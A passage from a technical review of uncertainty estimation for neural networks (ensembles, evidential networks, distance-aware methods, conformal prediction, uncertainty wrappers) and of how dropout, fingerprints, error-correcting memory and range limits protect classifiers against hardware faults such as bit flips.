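### What M networks cost

Training time, memory and run time all grow in proportion to the number of networks, M. Five is a common choice, and adding more brings diminishing returns. A network with 25 million 32-bit weights occupies 100 megabytes, so five occupy 500 megabytes. An ensemble of five can still run faster than dropout, because it needs five passes and dropout often uses ten or more. The larger obstacles are the extra training and, on a small embedded computer, the memory.

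Part of the measured advantage of ensembles may have other causes. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated, and that methods that need less computation can provide much of the same benefit. They recommend comparing methods that use the same amount of computation.

Most attempts to make ensembles cheaper let the members share weights. In BatchEnsemble, each layer has one shared weight matrix W, and member m uses

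Wₘ = W ⊙ (rₘ sₘᵀ)

where rₘ and sₘ are two short lists of numbers and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each member adds only 2,000. According to research from 2026 that Gillis and Trappenberg cite, the members then make almost identical predictions and detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. Snapshot ensembles save several sets of weights from one training run, which tend to stay close to a single solution. Other designs share the early layers and train separate final ones, so the members can only disagree about how to interpret features that they have in common. The more weights the members share, the less they tend to disagree.

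Developers can also add dropout to an ensemble. Njieutcheu Tassi (2024), in *Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, tested this on four image datasets. Running dropout inside every member separated correct from incorrect predictions better than dropout or an ensemble alone, but increased the calibration error and the run time. A new method, which averages features inside each member instead of dropping them at random, performed about as well and ran more than four times faster. Changes that reduced the calibration error made the separation worse, so a developer who needs a monitor to detect incorrect predictions may have to accept less well-calibrated confidence scores.

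### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates uncertainty in one pass. It outputs a distribution over the possible class probabilities, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs only one probability for each class. The distribution shows whether an even chance is based on plenty of evidence or very little.

The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αₖ for each class. In the original version, which Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, describe, the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each of K classes. Then

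αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σ αₖ, pₖ = αₖ / S, u = K / S

where pₖ is the expected probability of class k and u is the uncertainty. The table shows three possible results for a classifier with the classes pedestrian, cyclist and post.

| Evidence | Expected probabilities | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |

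The first two rows have the same probabilities for different reasons. The network detected no features it had learned in the first case, whereas in the second it detected well-learned features that fit all three classes equally, as with a blurred figure at dusk.

Teaching a network how much evidence to output is difficult because training labels give only the correct class. Developers combine a term that rewards accurate predictions with a penalty, weighted by a constant λ, that pulls the output towards the no-evidence distribution. Prior networks, one variant, also train on unfamiliar images and learn to output no evidence for them. How well this works depends on how well those images represent what the system will later encounter. Posterior networks avoid the need for extra images by estimating how densely the training examples cover each region of the network's internal features.

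### Do evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty?

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that most of the common training losses lead the network towards a fixed target. For several of them the target is

αₖ = 1 + ηₖ / λ

where ηₖ is the true probability of class k for that input. These probabilities sum to one, so S approaches K + 1/λ. With three classes and λ = 0.01, S is 103 and u is 0.03. With λ = 0.1, S is 13 and u is 0.23. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, although epistemic uncertainty should by definition shrink as data accumulate. The proof assumes ideal training, but Shen and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained real networks on datasets of increasing size. Accuracy improved, while the epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

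In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared evidential networks with a reference distribution, which consists of the predictions ordinary networks make for a given input when each is trained on a new sample of data. The spread of these predictions shows how much the answer depends on the particular training data. They built the reference from 100 artificial datasets for a small two-class problem. Without the penalty, one common type of loss produced a distribution with almost no spread. The penalty widened the distribution, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially in the region without training data.

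They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget". λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, and training only determines how that total is distributed among them. The absolute level of u therefore has no quantitative meaning, but an image with a higher u than another may well be less familiar. This could explain why evidential networks often do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

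Supporters of the method have partly accepted this criticism. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, agree that the uncertainty does not fall to zero with unlimited data. They interpret u as distributional uncertainty, which is uncertainty about an input's class probabilities when the network's weights are fixed. It therefore leaves out uncertainty about the weights themselves, which ensembles try to capture. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to clicks on search results, defends it as a useful heuristic. In that model, a penalty and early stopping keep the distribution from collapsing to a single point.

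Yoon and Kim offer a stronger reply. They replace the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one that can have several peaks, for example one near "pedestrian" and one near "post", and report that its epistemic uncertainty decreases with more data. Their loss has no penalty that pulls towards a no-evidence distribution, so Shen and colleagues' formula does not apply to it directly. But the loss does not reward spread either, and a distribution that collapsed to a point could minimise it. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify differences between its inputs, holds the evidence down. The level of uncertainty therefore probably still depends on a design choice, even if it now decreases with more data.

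As with dropout, a good ranking may be enough for a monitor, but any change to λ would require a new threshold. A u of 0.1 should not be used as a 10% chance of error in a safety calculation.

Shen and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by training several networks on different random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In their tests, this was among the best methods at detecting both unfamiliar images and wrong answers, and its epistemic uncertainty did shrink with more data. The final network needs only one pass at run time, but the developer still has to train all the original networks.

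### Distance-aware methods

Distance-aware methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. They compare features, the values in one of the network's last layers, rather than pixels, because moving the camera slightly changes most pixel values but almost none of the content. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), for example, fits a bell-shaped density to the features of each class after training. It assigns high epistemic uncertainty to an image whose features fall where the density is low, and uses the entropy of the softmax scores to measure aleatoric uncertainty. A related method, DUQ, measures the distance from an input's features to the centre of each class.

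An ordinary classifier's features can hide the very difference that matters. Training rewards only distinctions that help to separate the known classes, so a network that has never seen an electric scooter may give it the same features as a bicycle. Distance-aware methods therefore restrict the network during training, often with spectral normalisation. Many image networks consist of blocks that add a correction g(x) to their input x. If the restriction ensures that the corrections for two inputs x and x′ differ by at most half the distance between the inputs, then

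‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ½‖x − x′‖ = ½‖x − x′‖

Two different inputs then cannot have identical features. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten such blocks could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. A tighter restriction would preserve more of the distance, but also more irrelevant differences, which could reduce accuracy.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) applies this restriction and replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, note that Gaussian processes can give high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, and that engineers have used them since the early 2000s to build fast substitutes for slow simulations. In SNGP, the Gaussian process gives each raw score a variance v that grows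 with distance from the training data. A standard approximation divides the raw scores by √(1 + πv/8) before applying softmax. When v is 20, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, instead of the usual 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction therefore moves towards equal probabilities as inputs become less familiar, which counteracts the growth in confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

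These methods need one training run, with a small addition for the restriction or the density, and about one pass per input. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU and DUQ as equal to deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and SNGP as equal or slightly worse. They rate Monte Carlo dropout lower, but better than the ordinary softmax score. The ratings are rough because they combine studies with different networks and datasets. Gillis and Trappenberg also warn that the results of DDU and similar methods depend on architecture and training.

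Distance is also a weak indicator of errors on familiar inputs. If the training set contains many half-hidden pedestrians that nobody labelled, a new half-hidden pedestrian lies close to the training data, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the network is wrong.

### Split conformal prediction

Unlike the methods discussed so far, conformal prediction guarantees how often the system will be wrong, under one condition. It works with any trained model and replaces the single prediction with a set of classes, or an interval in regression, that contains the truth at a rate the developer chooses. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, keeps some labelled examples out of training and uses them for calibration.

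The developer first chooses a score that is high when a label fits the model's output badly. A common choice is one minus the softmax score of that label. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Compute the score of the correct label for each of the n calibration examples.
2. Choose an error level α and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold q, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most q.

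With n = 999 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 950, so q is the 950th smallest score. If q is 0.8, the set contains every class with a softmax score of at least 0.2. An image with softmax scores of 0.67 for pedestrian, 0.24 for cyclist and 0.09 for post gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}.

The guarantee follows from counting. Add the score of the new input's correct label to the 999 calibration scores and sort all 1,000. If the new example is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions, assuming no ties. The set contains the correct label exactly when that score is no greater than q, which means it is among the 950 smallest. The probability of this is 950/1,000, or 95%. In general, if Y is the correct label and C(X) the set for input X,

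P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The argument does not require the model to be accurate or calibrated. A poor model still reaches 95% coverage, but with larger prediction sets, which may be too large to be useful. At α = 0.05, the method needs at least 19 calibration examples. With only 10, the threshold would be the 11th smallest of 10 scores, which does not exist, so the set has to include every class.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points if the set has 999 examples and by about 2 points if it has 99.

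In regression, the score used in conformal prediction can be the size of the error, which gives every input an interval of the same width. Dividing the error by the standard deviation from an ensemble or dropout makes the intervals wider where the network is less certain. Conformal prediction can therefore correct the scale of an uncertainty estimate, but it still relies on that estimate to distinguish easy inputs from hard ones.

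### When the guarantee fails or misleads

The step in which every position is equally likely requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one would be just as probable in any other order. This holds if all of them are random draws from the same conditions. It fails if the developer calibrates in summer and the car drives in winter. It can also fail with video, because 999 consecutive frames from one street are nearly identical and give little information about the next street. An unfamiliar input also breaks the condition, and the network may confidently give it a small set that omits the correct answer.

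Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to all inputs together and not to each kind of input. Suppose 90% of a car's images come from daytime and 10% from night. If the sets contain the truth for 99% of the daytime images and only 59% of the night images, the overall coverage is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95

The system meets its 95% target overall while missing the correct answer in 41% of night images. A developer who suspects this can calibrate day and night separately, which gives each its own guarantee. But this requires enough labelled night images, and the guarantees cover only groups that someone has thought to separate.

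The 95% coverage is an average over all prediction sets, so sets with only one class can be wrong more than 5% of the time. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 600 get a single class and the rest get several. About 50 of the 1,000 sets will miss the true class. If all 50 are single-class sets, 8.3% of the single-class sets are wrong, and the car would act on them without extra caution. Conformal sets for detected boxes also don't help with a pedestrian the detector missed.

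### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper estimates how often the network is wrong in conditions like the present ones. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, have developed the idea since 2019. The institute explains that the German specification *DIN SPEC 92005*, public since January 2024, uses wrappers as an example of how to meet requirements for uncertainty estimates.

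The wrapper is a second, simpler model outside the network. It takes in factors that affect input quality, such as darkness, rain, blur and object size. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, uses these factors to sort labelled examples into groups with different error rates. The developer then counts the network's errors in each group on fresh data and calculates a statistical upper bound on that group's true error rate.

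Suppose the network makes 3 errors on 300 images taken in clear daylight. The observed error rate is 1%, but because the sample is small, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 2.6%. On 100 images taken in rain at night, it makes 12 errors, and the upper bound is about 19%. At run time, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and outputs its bound, 2.6% or 19%, along with the network's prediction. Low bounds require a lot of data, since even a group with no errors in 300 images would get a bound of about 1%. With 20 groups at 95% confidence, about one bound could be expected to be too low.

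In the day and night example, a wrapper reports the two error rates separately if darkness is among its factors. A safety engineer can also check why an image received a particular figure, which is difficult with an ensemble. However, all images in a group get the same figure. The woman with the reflective board stands in clear daylight, so the wrapper would output 2.6% for her, as it would for any other pedestrian in those conditions. The bound also assumes that the fresh data are representative of the images the group will contain in use.

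### Costs and assumptions compared

Developers can combine several of these methods. For example, a distance-aware network can supply the scores for conformal prediction, and a wrapper can use an ensemble's disagreement as one of its factors. The table gives each method's requirements as multiples of those of one ordinary network. The figures for training and run time follow Gillis and Trappenberg, except those for wrappers, which they do not cover.

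| Method | Training | Memory for weights | Run time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, T passes | 1× | 1× | T× | Thinned networks disagree where the prediction is unreliable |
| Deep ensemble, M networks | M× | M× | M× | Separately trained networks disagree where data are missing |
| Evidential network | 1× | About 1× | 1× | The network learns to report less evidence on unfamiliar inputs |
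| Distance-aware network | Slightly over 1× | About 1× | About 1× | Unfamiliar inputs have features far from those of the training data |
| Conformal prediction | None beyond the base model, but needs calibration data | No extra network | Negligible extra | Calibration and new examples are exchangeable |
| Uncertainty wrapper | A small extra model and labelled data for each group | Negligible extra | Negligible extra, if the quality factors are available | Test data in each group represent its conditions in use |

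## Can dropout and uncertainty estimates protect a network against hardware faults?

The methods compared above all assume that the hardware computes correctly. When it doesn't, they might still help in two ways. Training with dropout might let a network keep working when some of its units fail, and an uncertainty estimate might reveal a hardware fault during operation. A network may have either property without the other, since it can tolerate a failed unit without giving a warning, or detect a fault without correcting the output.

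### Training with missing units

Around 1990, long before dropout, engineers trained small networks with randomly disabled units to make them tolerate faults. They reasoned that a network that cannot rely on any one unit should also survive the loss of one. *Robust Neural Networks* (Morais, 2021) groups dropout with fault-injection training as methods that change the learning procedure to make the finished network more robust. When dropout switches off a unit during training, the unit outputs zero, just as a dead unit would.

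In *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, Senysh and Bychkov (2025) tested this on NeuroComp, a platform that runs every neuron on its own microcontroller. The network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output. They trained it on 5,000 artificial examples with a dropout rate of 0.5, then disabled hidden neurons and measured the mean squared error on 1,000 new examples.

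| Disabled neurons (of 20) | Error with dropout training | Error without dropout training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0142 | 0.0128 |
| 3 | 0.0168 (+18%) | 0.0312 (+144%) |
| 5 | 0.0211 (+49%) | 0.0687 (+437%) |

Dropout made the undamaged network about 11% worse, but with three neurons missing, the dropout network had roughly half the error of the network trained without it. Physically disconnecting the microcontrollers gave similar results, with the error rising by 5% for one lost neuron, 20% for three and 45% for five. The paper concludes that losing four to seven neurons causes a degradation of 10% to 30%, but the increases it measured run from 30% to 180%. The experiment also used one artificial task and twenty hidden neurons, which is much simpler than a pedestrian detector with millions of weights.

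The error probably still grows partly because, unlike in dropout training, nothing scales up the remaining outputs after a real failure. If three of the ten neurons in a layer fail, the next layer receives about 30% less input than usual. A system that identified the failed neurons could rescale the rest, and NeuroComp detects a silent module within about 50 milliseconds.

These tests also depend on failed modules producing no output. Hardware can instead have a stuck-at fault, in which a memory cell or signal line permanently holds a 0 or a 1. A neuron stuck at zero affects the next layer like dropout, but one stuck at a high value keeps sending a wrong signal, which dropout training never simulates.

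### Why bit flips are different

Dropout never produces an extreme value, whereas flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight can change it from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The other units cannot compensate for a value that large, because their contributions are negligible beside it.

Some flips do resemble dropout. Flipping the second exponent bit of the same weight divides it by 2⁶⁴, leaving about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, which effectively removes the connection. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) found that the weights in three image classifiers were clustered closely around zero. In such weights, the top exponent bit is always 0 and the next three are almost always 1. Flipping one of those three therefore shrinks the weight, and only flipping the top bit makes it enormous.

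They then flipped one random bit per image, 100,000 times for each network. Among images that the undamaged network classified correctly, flips in the weights led to a wrong class in 1.8% to 2.4% of cases, and the top exponent bit caused more than 99% of these errors. A random flip hits that bit one time in 32, so about 57% to 77% of top-bit flips must have changed the classification. Flips in intermediate results followed a less uniform pattern because these values vary more. The top bit caused 96% of the errors in ResNet-50, but only 40% in VGG-16 and 25% in AlexNet.

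Dropout training should therefore help mainly with bit flips that were already nearly harmless, and it offers no obvious protection against the few that cause most of the damage.

### The Coimbra fault-injection study

Natural hardware faults are too rare to study as they occur, so researchers cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. At the University of Coimbra, Morais injected faults into LeNet, a small image classifier, and a larger variant with an extra layer and more neurons. The experiments used datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), as well as CIFAR-10.

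A tool called ucXception flipped bits in the processor's registers, which hold the values in current use, while a network was classifying its test images. Each experiment covered 27 registers of 64 bits and flipped each bit five times, for a total of 8,640 injections. Morais counted a silent corruption if accuracy fell below normal without a crash or a hang, and counted a bit as causing silent corruption if any of its five flips had this result.

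The table shows how three methods changed the rate of silent corruption compared with the same network without them. Range limits cap the values that pass between layers. Bit-flip training, which Morais calls stimulated dropout, works like dropout, but instead of setting each selected output to zero, it flips a random bit other than the sign bit.

| Dataset | Dropout | Range limits | Bit-flip training (small network only) |
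|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Higher in both networks | Lower in both, with a best result of −69% | −39% |
| Fashion-MNIST | +5% in the small network, −4% to +17% in the larger | Higher in the small network, lower in the larger | −68% |
| GTSRB | Lower in both, with a best result of −41% | Higher in the small network, lower in the larger | Lower |
| CIFAR-10 | +3% in the small network, −5% to +2.5% in the larger | 3% to 22% higher | Lower |

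Dropout helped consistently only on the traffic signs. Many of the other differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. For example, the larger MNIST network without protection had a silent-corruption rate of roughly 6%, or about 110 of the 1,728 register bits. Chance could easily change that count by ten, or about 9%. Results also differed between computers, so Morais ran all the tests on one machine.

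Adding neurons did not help either. On MNIST, both doubling and halving the number of neurons in the fully connected layers raised the rate of silent corruption, by about 70% to 90% in the small network and 11% to 16% in the larger one. Since opposite changes had similar effects, the increases may reflect differences between individual trained networks more than the amount of redundancy.

Bit-flip training did best, which fits the argument about extreme values, since the network trains on the kind of error it will later encounter. But it took 31 times as long as ordinary training for the small network and 52 times as long for the larger one, so Morais left the larger one out of the fault tests. The bit-flip network also ran on an older version of the machine-learning software than the other networks, which may account for part of the difference.

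Registers hold memory addresses and loop counters as well as the network's numbers, so the study tested the whole program. No training method can protect a network from a processor that reads the wrong address.

### Can disagreement between passes reveal a fault?

The second claim is that uncertainty estimates can help detect hardware faults. Suppose a system runs ten dropout passes, and each estimates a pedestrian's distance as about 20 metres. If radiation corrupts an intermediate value during one pass and that pass returns 60 metres, the mean rises to 24 and the standard deviation to 12. The monitor raises an alarm, and the median is still a usable 20 metres. In this case, the repeated passes expose the error much as repeating a calculation would.

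A flipped or stuck bit in a stored weight is present in all ten passes. If it adds 40 metres to each estimate, the estimates cluster around 60 metres instead of the correct 20. Their spread does not change, so the monitor detects no unusual uncertainty.

Dropout can still expose a permanent fault if it sometimes switches off the faulty unit. If the unit adds an error d whenever it is active and r is the dropout rate, the fault contributes

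r(1 − r)d²

to the variance. With r at 0.2 and d at 40 metres, this is 256, equivalent to a standard deviation of 16 metres. But the formula applies only if dropout acts on the faulty unit itself. Many networks use dropout only near the output, so a fault in an early layer reaches every pass.

In a classifier, a fault can lower the measured uncertainty. If a corrupted weight gives one class an enormous raw score on every pass, that class's softmax score is always 1, and both predictive entropy and mutual information fall to zero. This is consistent with Qutub and colleagues' finding that YOLOv3's average confidence rose to about 1.00 when they flipped bits in its weights.

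The faulty chip also computes the uncertainty estimate and compares it with the threshold, so one fault could both corrupt the prediction and suppress the alarm. A deep ensemble is less vulnerable because each member has its own weights, so a bit flip in one member's weights leaves the others intact. But if all the members run on the same processor, a fault in its arithmetic can still affect them all.

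A detector for permanent faults therefore needs a baseline, such as a record of how the network behaves on healthy hardware. The next three methods all use one.

### The uncertainty fingerprint

Ahmed and Tahoori (2024), in *Concurrent Self-testing of Neural Networks Using Uncertainty Fingerprint*, add a second output layer, or head, to a network. The original head makes the prediction. The new one receives the same internal features and produces several numbers, the largest of which is the fingerprint. Training proceeds in two stages. The developer first trains the network normally on 80% of the training data, then freezes it and trains only the new head on the remaining 20%, to minimise

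α × average of (1 − max f(x))²

where f(x) is the list of outputs from the new head for input x, and α is a constant. On healthy hardware, the fingerprint is then close to 1 for most inputs. A fault that changes the internal features should move it away from 1. The developer records the range between the 2.5th and 95th percentiles of the fingerprint on held-out images, and the system raises an alarm whenever a value falls outside it.

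Ahmed and Tahoori tested four networks with binary weights, which can only be +1 or −1. They injected stuck-at faults and random flips into the weights and the intermediate results, with 100 runs at each fault rate. When a network's accuracy had dropped by more than 20%, which they call non-functional, the fingerprint generally flagged close to 100% of inputs, although the median was about 85% on CIFAR-10 with 15% of values stuck.

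Milder damage was harder to detect. When permanent faults affected 5% of values in the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell by only 2% on average and the fingerprint flagged about 20% of inputs. That is about twice the healthy network's false-alarm rate of 9.72%. Ahmed and Tahoori consider such faults benign because they barely reduce accuracy, but faults can accumulate.

The false alarm rate ranged from 7.25% to 12.5% across the four datasets, mostly because the chosen percentiles leave 7.5% of healthy values outside the range. A camera running at 30 frames per second would trigger about three false alarms a second at the CIFAR-10 rate. Widening the range to the 1.5th through 97th percentiles lowered the false alarm rate to between 5.75% and 8.65%, but also cut detection by about 2%.

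A system could detect a permanent fault by counting alarms over many frames. In 100 independent frames, a healthy CIFAR-10 network would produce about 10 alarms and the mildly damaged one about 20, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so a real system would need more of them. If a transient fault affects only a single frame, the detector has only one opportunity to catch it.

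The method adds at most 5.5% to the number of weights and 0.05% to the arithmetic, whereas twenty dropout passes add 1,900% to the arithmetic. But both heads share the same features, so a fault in the prediction head alone leaves the fingerprint unchanged. Ahmed and Tahoori also assume that inputs in use resemble the training data. Fog or an unfamiliar object could also change the fingerprint, and the alarm would not distinguish this from a hardware fault.

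The fault rates are also much higher than a single particle strike would cause. At a rate of 5%, a network with ten million weights would have half a million wrong ones. Flipping a binary weight only reverses its sign, so serious damage takes many faults. The tests therefore represent ageing or badly manufactured memory better than they represent a single bit flip in a 32-bit weight, which can ruin a prediction.

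### When the dropout hardware is faulty

Monte Carlo dropout needs random numbers, and the hardware that supplies them can fail. In *Testing Spintronics Implemented Monte Carlo Dropout-Based Bayesian Neural Networks*, Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues (2024) simulated faults in a design for spintronic chips, which store bits as the direction of magnetisation in magnetic elements. These elements switch somewhat unpredictably when a suitable current flows through them, and the design uses this randomness to decide which units to drop.

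Testing such a chip is awkward because the same input gives a different result each time, even when nothing is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues first ran each training image through the healthy network 200 times, with 20 passes per run. They kept the 100 images whose uncertainty varied least and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that uncertainty. During a later test, a value outside

μ − 3σ to μ + 3σ

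counts as a sign of a fault. To limit false alarms, they used a voting rule based on four positive results.

In experiments with 1,000 injected faults at each fault rate, the test in most cases detected 100% of critical faults, meaning those that noticeably reduced accuracy. In the worst case it detected 89.1%. The false-alarm rate was 10% or less. Unlike the fingerprint, this test runs periodically on stored images, so it will miss a transient fault that appears and disappears between tests.

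Faults in up to 20% of the dropout module's bits did not change accuracy and usually did not affect the uncertainty estimates either. In two of the three designs, however, random bit flips and bits stuck at 0 made the network overconfident. If all layers shared one dropout module, a stuck-at fault could reduce the uncertainty to zero. Predictions on familiar images would then look as good as before, even though the uncertainty monitor had stopped working.

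The test detected all of these critical faults because it has a lower limit as well as an upper one. An ordinary uncertainty monitor, which raises an alarm only when uncertainty is high, would miss them. Software can fail in the same way, since a random number generator that returned the same sequence on every pass would make all the passes identical. Running a few stored images with known levels of uncertainty at start-up would expose such a fault.

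### A second network that checks the scores

*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) adds a small supervising network that uses the main classifier's raw scores to detect misclassifications caused by hardware faults. In an example with handwritten digits, the classifier labelled a 5 as a 7 after a random bit flip. The score for 6 is usually the lowest for a genuine 7, but here it was among the highest, which indicated that the label was wrong.

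The training data came from flipping single bits in the classifier's weights and biases and recording its scores. Half of the examples were misclassifications caused by a flip. A quarter came from the undamaged classifier, and a quarter from damaged classifiers that still gave the right answer. The weights and biases were in a 16-bit fixed-point format, in which a single flip can change a weight by at most 32. That is a large change for a weight near zero, but far smaller than the change from flipping the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight.

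| Main network | Dataset | Fault-caused errors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-Small | ImageNet | 95.4% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 92.3% | 3.8% |
| MNASNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 7.6% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 7.2% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 12.0% |

The two networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had fewer false alarms than the three for CIFAR-10. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest that 1,000 scores give the supervising network more information than 10. The supervising network increases the number of weights by only 0.3% to 1.1%, and the main network needs no retraining.

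Performance varied more across networks when many bits flipped at once, a case the training data did not include. With one bit in a million flipped, the supervised system's accuracy was 16 percentage points lower than without faults for EfficientNetV2-Small and 4 to 11 points lower for the three CIFAR-10 networks, but 18 points higher for ResNet-50.

Errors caused by faults would be much rarer in operation than in the test data, where they made up half the examples. If a bit flip corrupted one classification in a million, then at the rates for EfficientNetV2-Small, a million classifications would produce about 25,700 false alarms and probably one true one. The system would therefore need a quick response to alarms. Cano-Páez and colleagues recommend reloading the weights and repeating the calculation, which is a form of rollback.

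They also used only images that the undamaged classifier gets right. Even without a fault, ResNet-50 misclassifies about 19% of the ImageNet test images, and the published rates do not show how the supervising network reacts to those images. It might flag some of them, which could be useful, but reloading the weights would not correct the errors.

### Error-correcting memory

Conventional protection starts with error-correcting codes in memory, which store check bits with each word of data, commonly 8 for every 64 bits. When the processor reads a word, the hardware recomputes the check bits. If a single bit has flipped, the mismatch identifies it and the hardware flips it back. This restores the weights exactly and doesn't raise false alarms on unusual images.

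The need for protection against hardware faults depends on the environment. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day for memory in low Earth orbit. A network with 25 million 32-bit weights has 800 million bits, so it would have a flip about every two and a half days, and a flip in a weight's top exponent bit about every 80 days. Extreme solar events can raise the rate in geostationary orbit to 10⁻² per bit per day, or eight million flips a day in the same network.

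Common error-correcting codes can correct only one flipped bit per word, and they protect stored data but not the arithmetic performed on it. The check bits take up space, and Ahmed and Tahoori cite a measurement in which error checking made a program take 2.5 times as long. Designers therefore sometimes protect only selected parts of the memory.

A single parity bit adds less overhead, but it can only show that a word contains an error. Weight nulling, a method Cano-Páez and colleagues describe, uses parity to detect a damaged weight and then replaces the weight with a value chosen to limit the distortion. They list no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with up to one bit in 10,000 wrong. If the replacement value is zero, a detected bit flip has the effect of removing a connection, which is much closer to what dropout training prepares a network for.

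### Range limits

Range supervision checks for values far outside the normal range, because the most damaging bit flips produce them. The developer runs the healthy network on a large set of images and records the smallest and largest values at selected layers, which serve as limits. Geissler and colleagues used about 143,000 ImageNet training images and obtained upper limits that varied by layer, from 1 to 45 for ResNet-50 and from 20 to 360 for VGG-16. At run time, added layers compare every value with these limits.

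When a single flip could occur in any of the 32 bits, between 98.9% and 100% of the silent misclassifications came with out-of-range values. The limits triggered no alarms on the test images when there was no fault. Some alarms detected real faults that left the classification correct, mostly flips in intermediate results.

A method called Ranger replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest limit, while clipping replaces it with zero. The table shows the share of correct image classifications that became wrong after ten flips of sign or exponent bits in the weights.

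| Network | No protection | Nearest limit (Ranger) | Zero (clipping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| AlexNet | 62.4% | 54.9% | 1.2% |

A damaged weight can corrupt a whole map of values. Ranger leaves many of them at the highest level the layer normally produces, which still looks like strong evidence for some feature. Clipping sets them to zero instead, and the remaining features are usually enough to classify the image. The result resembles dropout, as it does with weight nulling. Morais combined dropout with range limits on MNIST and found no improvement over range limits alone, but that version replaced out-of-range values with the nearest limit, so it did not test dropout with clipping to zero.

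Morais's weaker findings for range limits do not necessarily contradict these results. Many register faults affect addresses or instructions, which range limits do not check. Morais also set the upper limit at the 99th percentile of normal values rather than the maximum, so it also altered some fault-free values.

### A prototype safety case

Geissler and colleagues built their measurements into a prototype safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Its main goal is that the system is sufficiently safe in the presence of soft errors. Three further goals support it: the system detects critical soft errors, it mitigates them, and it does not make the remaining errors more severe. They express the risk from each type of fault as

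P(loss) = P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))]

and multiply this by the severity of the result. P(failure) is the probability of the soft error itself, which range limits cannot change. Adding the two terms slightly overstates the loss when both detection and mitigation can fail, so the formula errs on the side of caution.

The severity test used photographs from traffic cameras in 11 classes. An error counted as critical if it moved an object to a less vulnerable group, for example from pedestrian to car or from car to background. After ten weight flips, an unprotected ResNet-50 misclassified 33.1% of the images it had previously got right, including 12.0% that were critical errors. With clipping, both figures were 0.0%. Flips in intermediate results caused fewer errors (20.1%), but most were critical (15.5%) because the flips tended to make the network classify objects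 as background.

The argument depends on several stated assumptions. The images the system processes in use must resemble the test data, and the simulated flips must represent real ones. The probability of a soft error must be known, and the user has to define "sufficiently safe". Some faults produce infinite or undefined results, which are easy to detect but impossible to clip, so the system also needs a fallback or time to repeat the calculation.

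The method also assumes that numbers have eight exponent bits, as in the 32-bit format, because it relies on harmful flips producing huge values. In the fixed-point format that Cano-Páez and colleagues used, a harmful flip might stay within the limits, so the detection rates would not apply. Unfamiliar images may produce unusually large values even on healthy hardware, and clipping would then remove real information about a scene that is already difficult for the network.

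### Duplicated hardware

Redundant hardware detects a fault without assuming what a wrong value looks like, but voting among three copies takes about three times the chip area. Safe-NEureka, a neural-network accelerator for satellites, combines several kinds of protection to save area. In redundancy mode, the two halves of its main computing array perform the same calculation and the chip compares the results. If they differ, a hardware mechanism recovers from the fault and the work continues.

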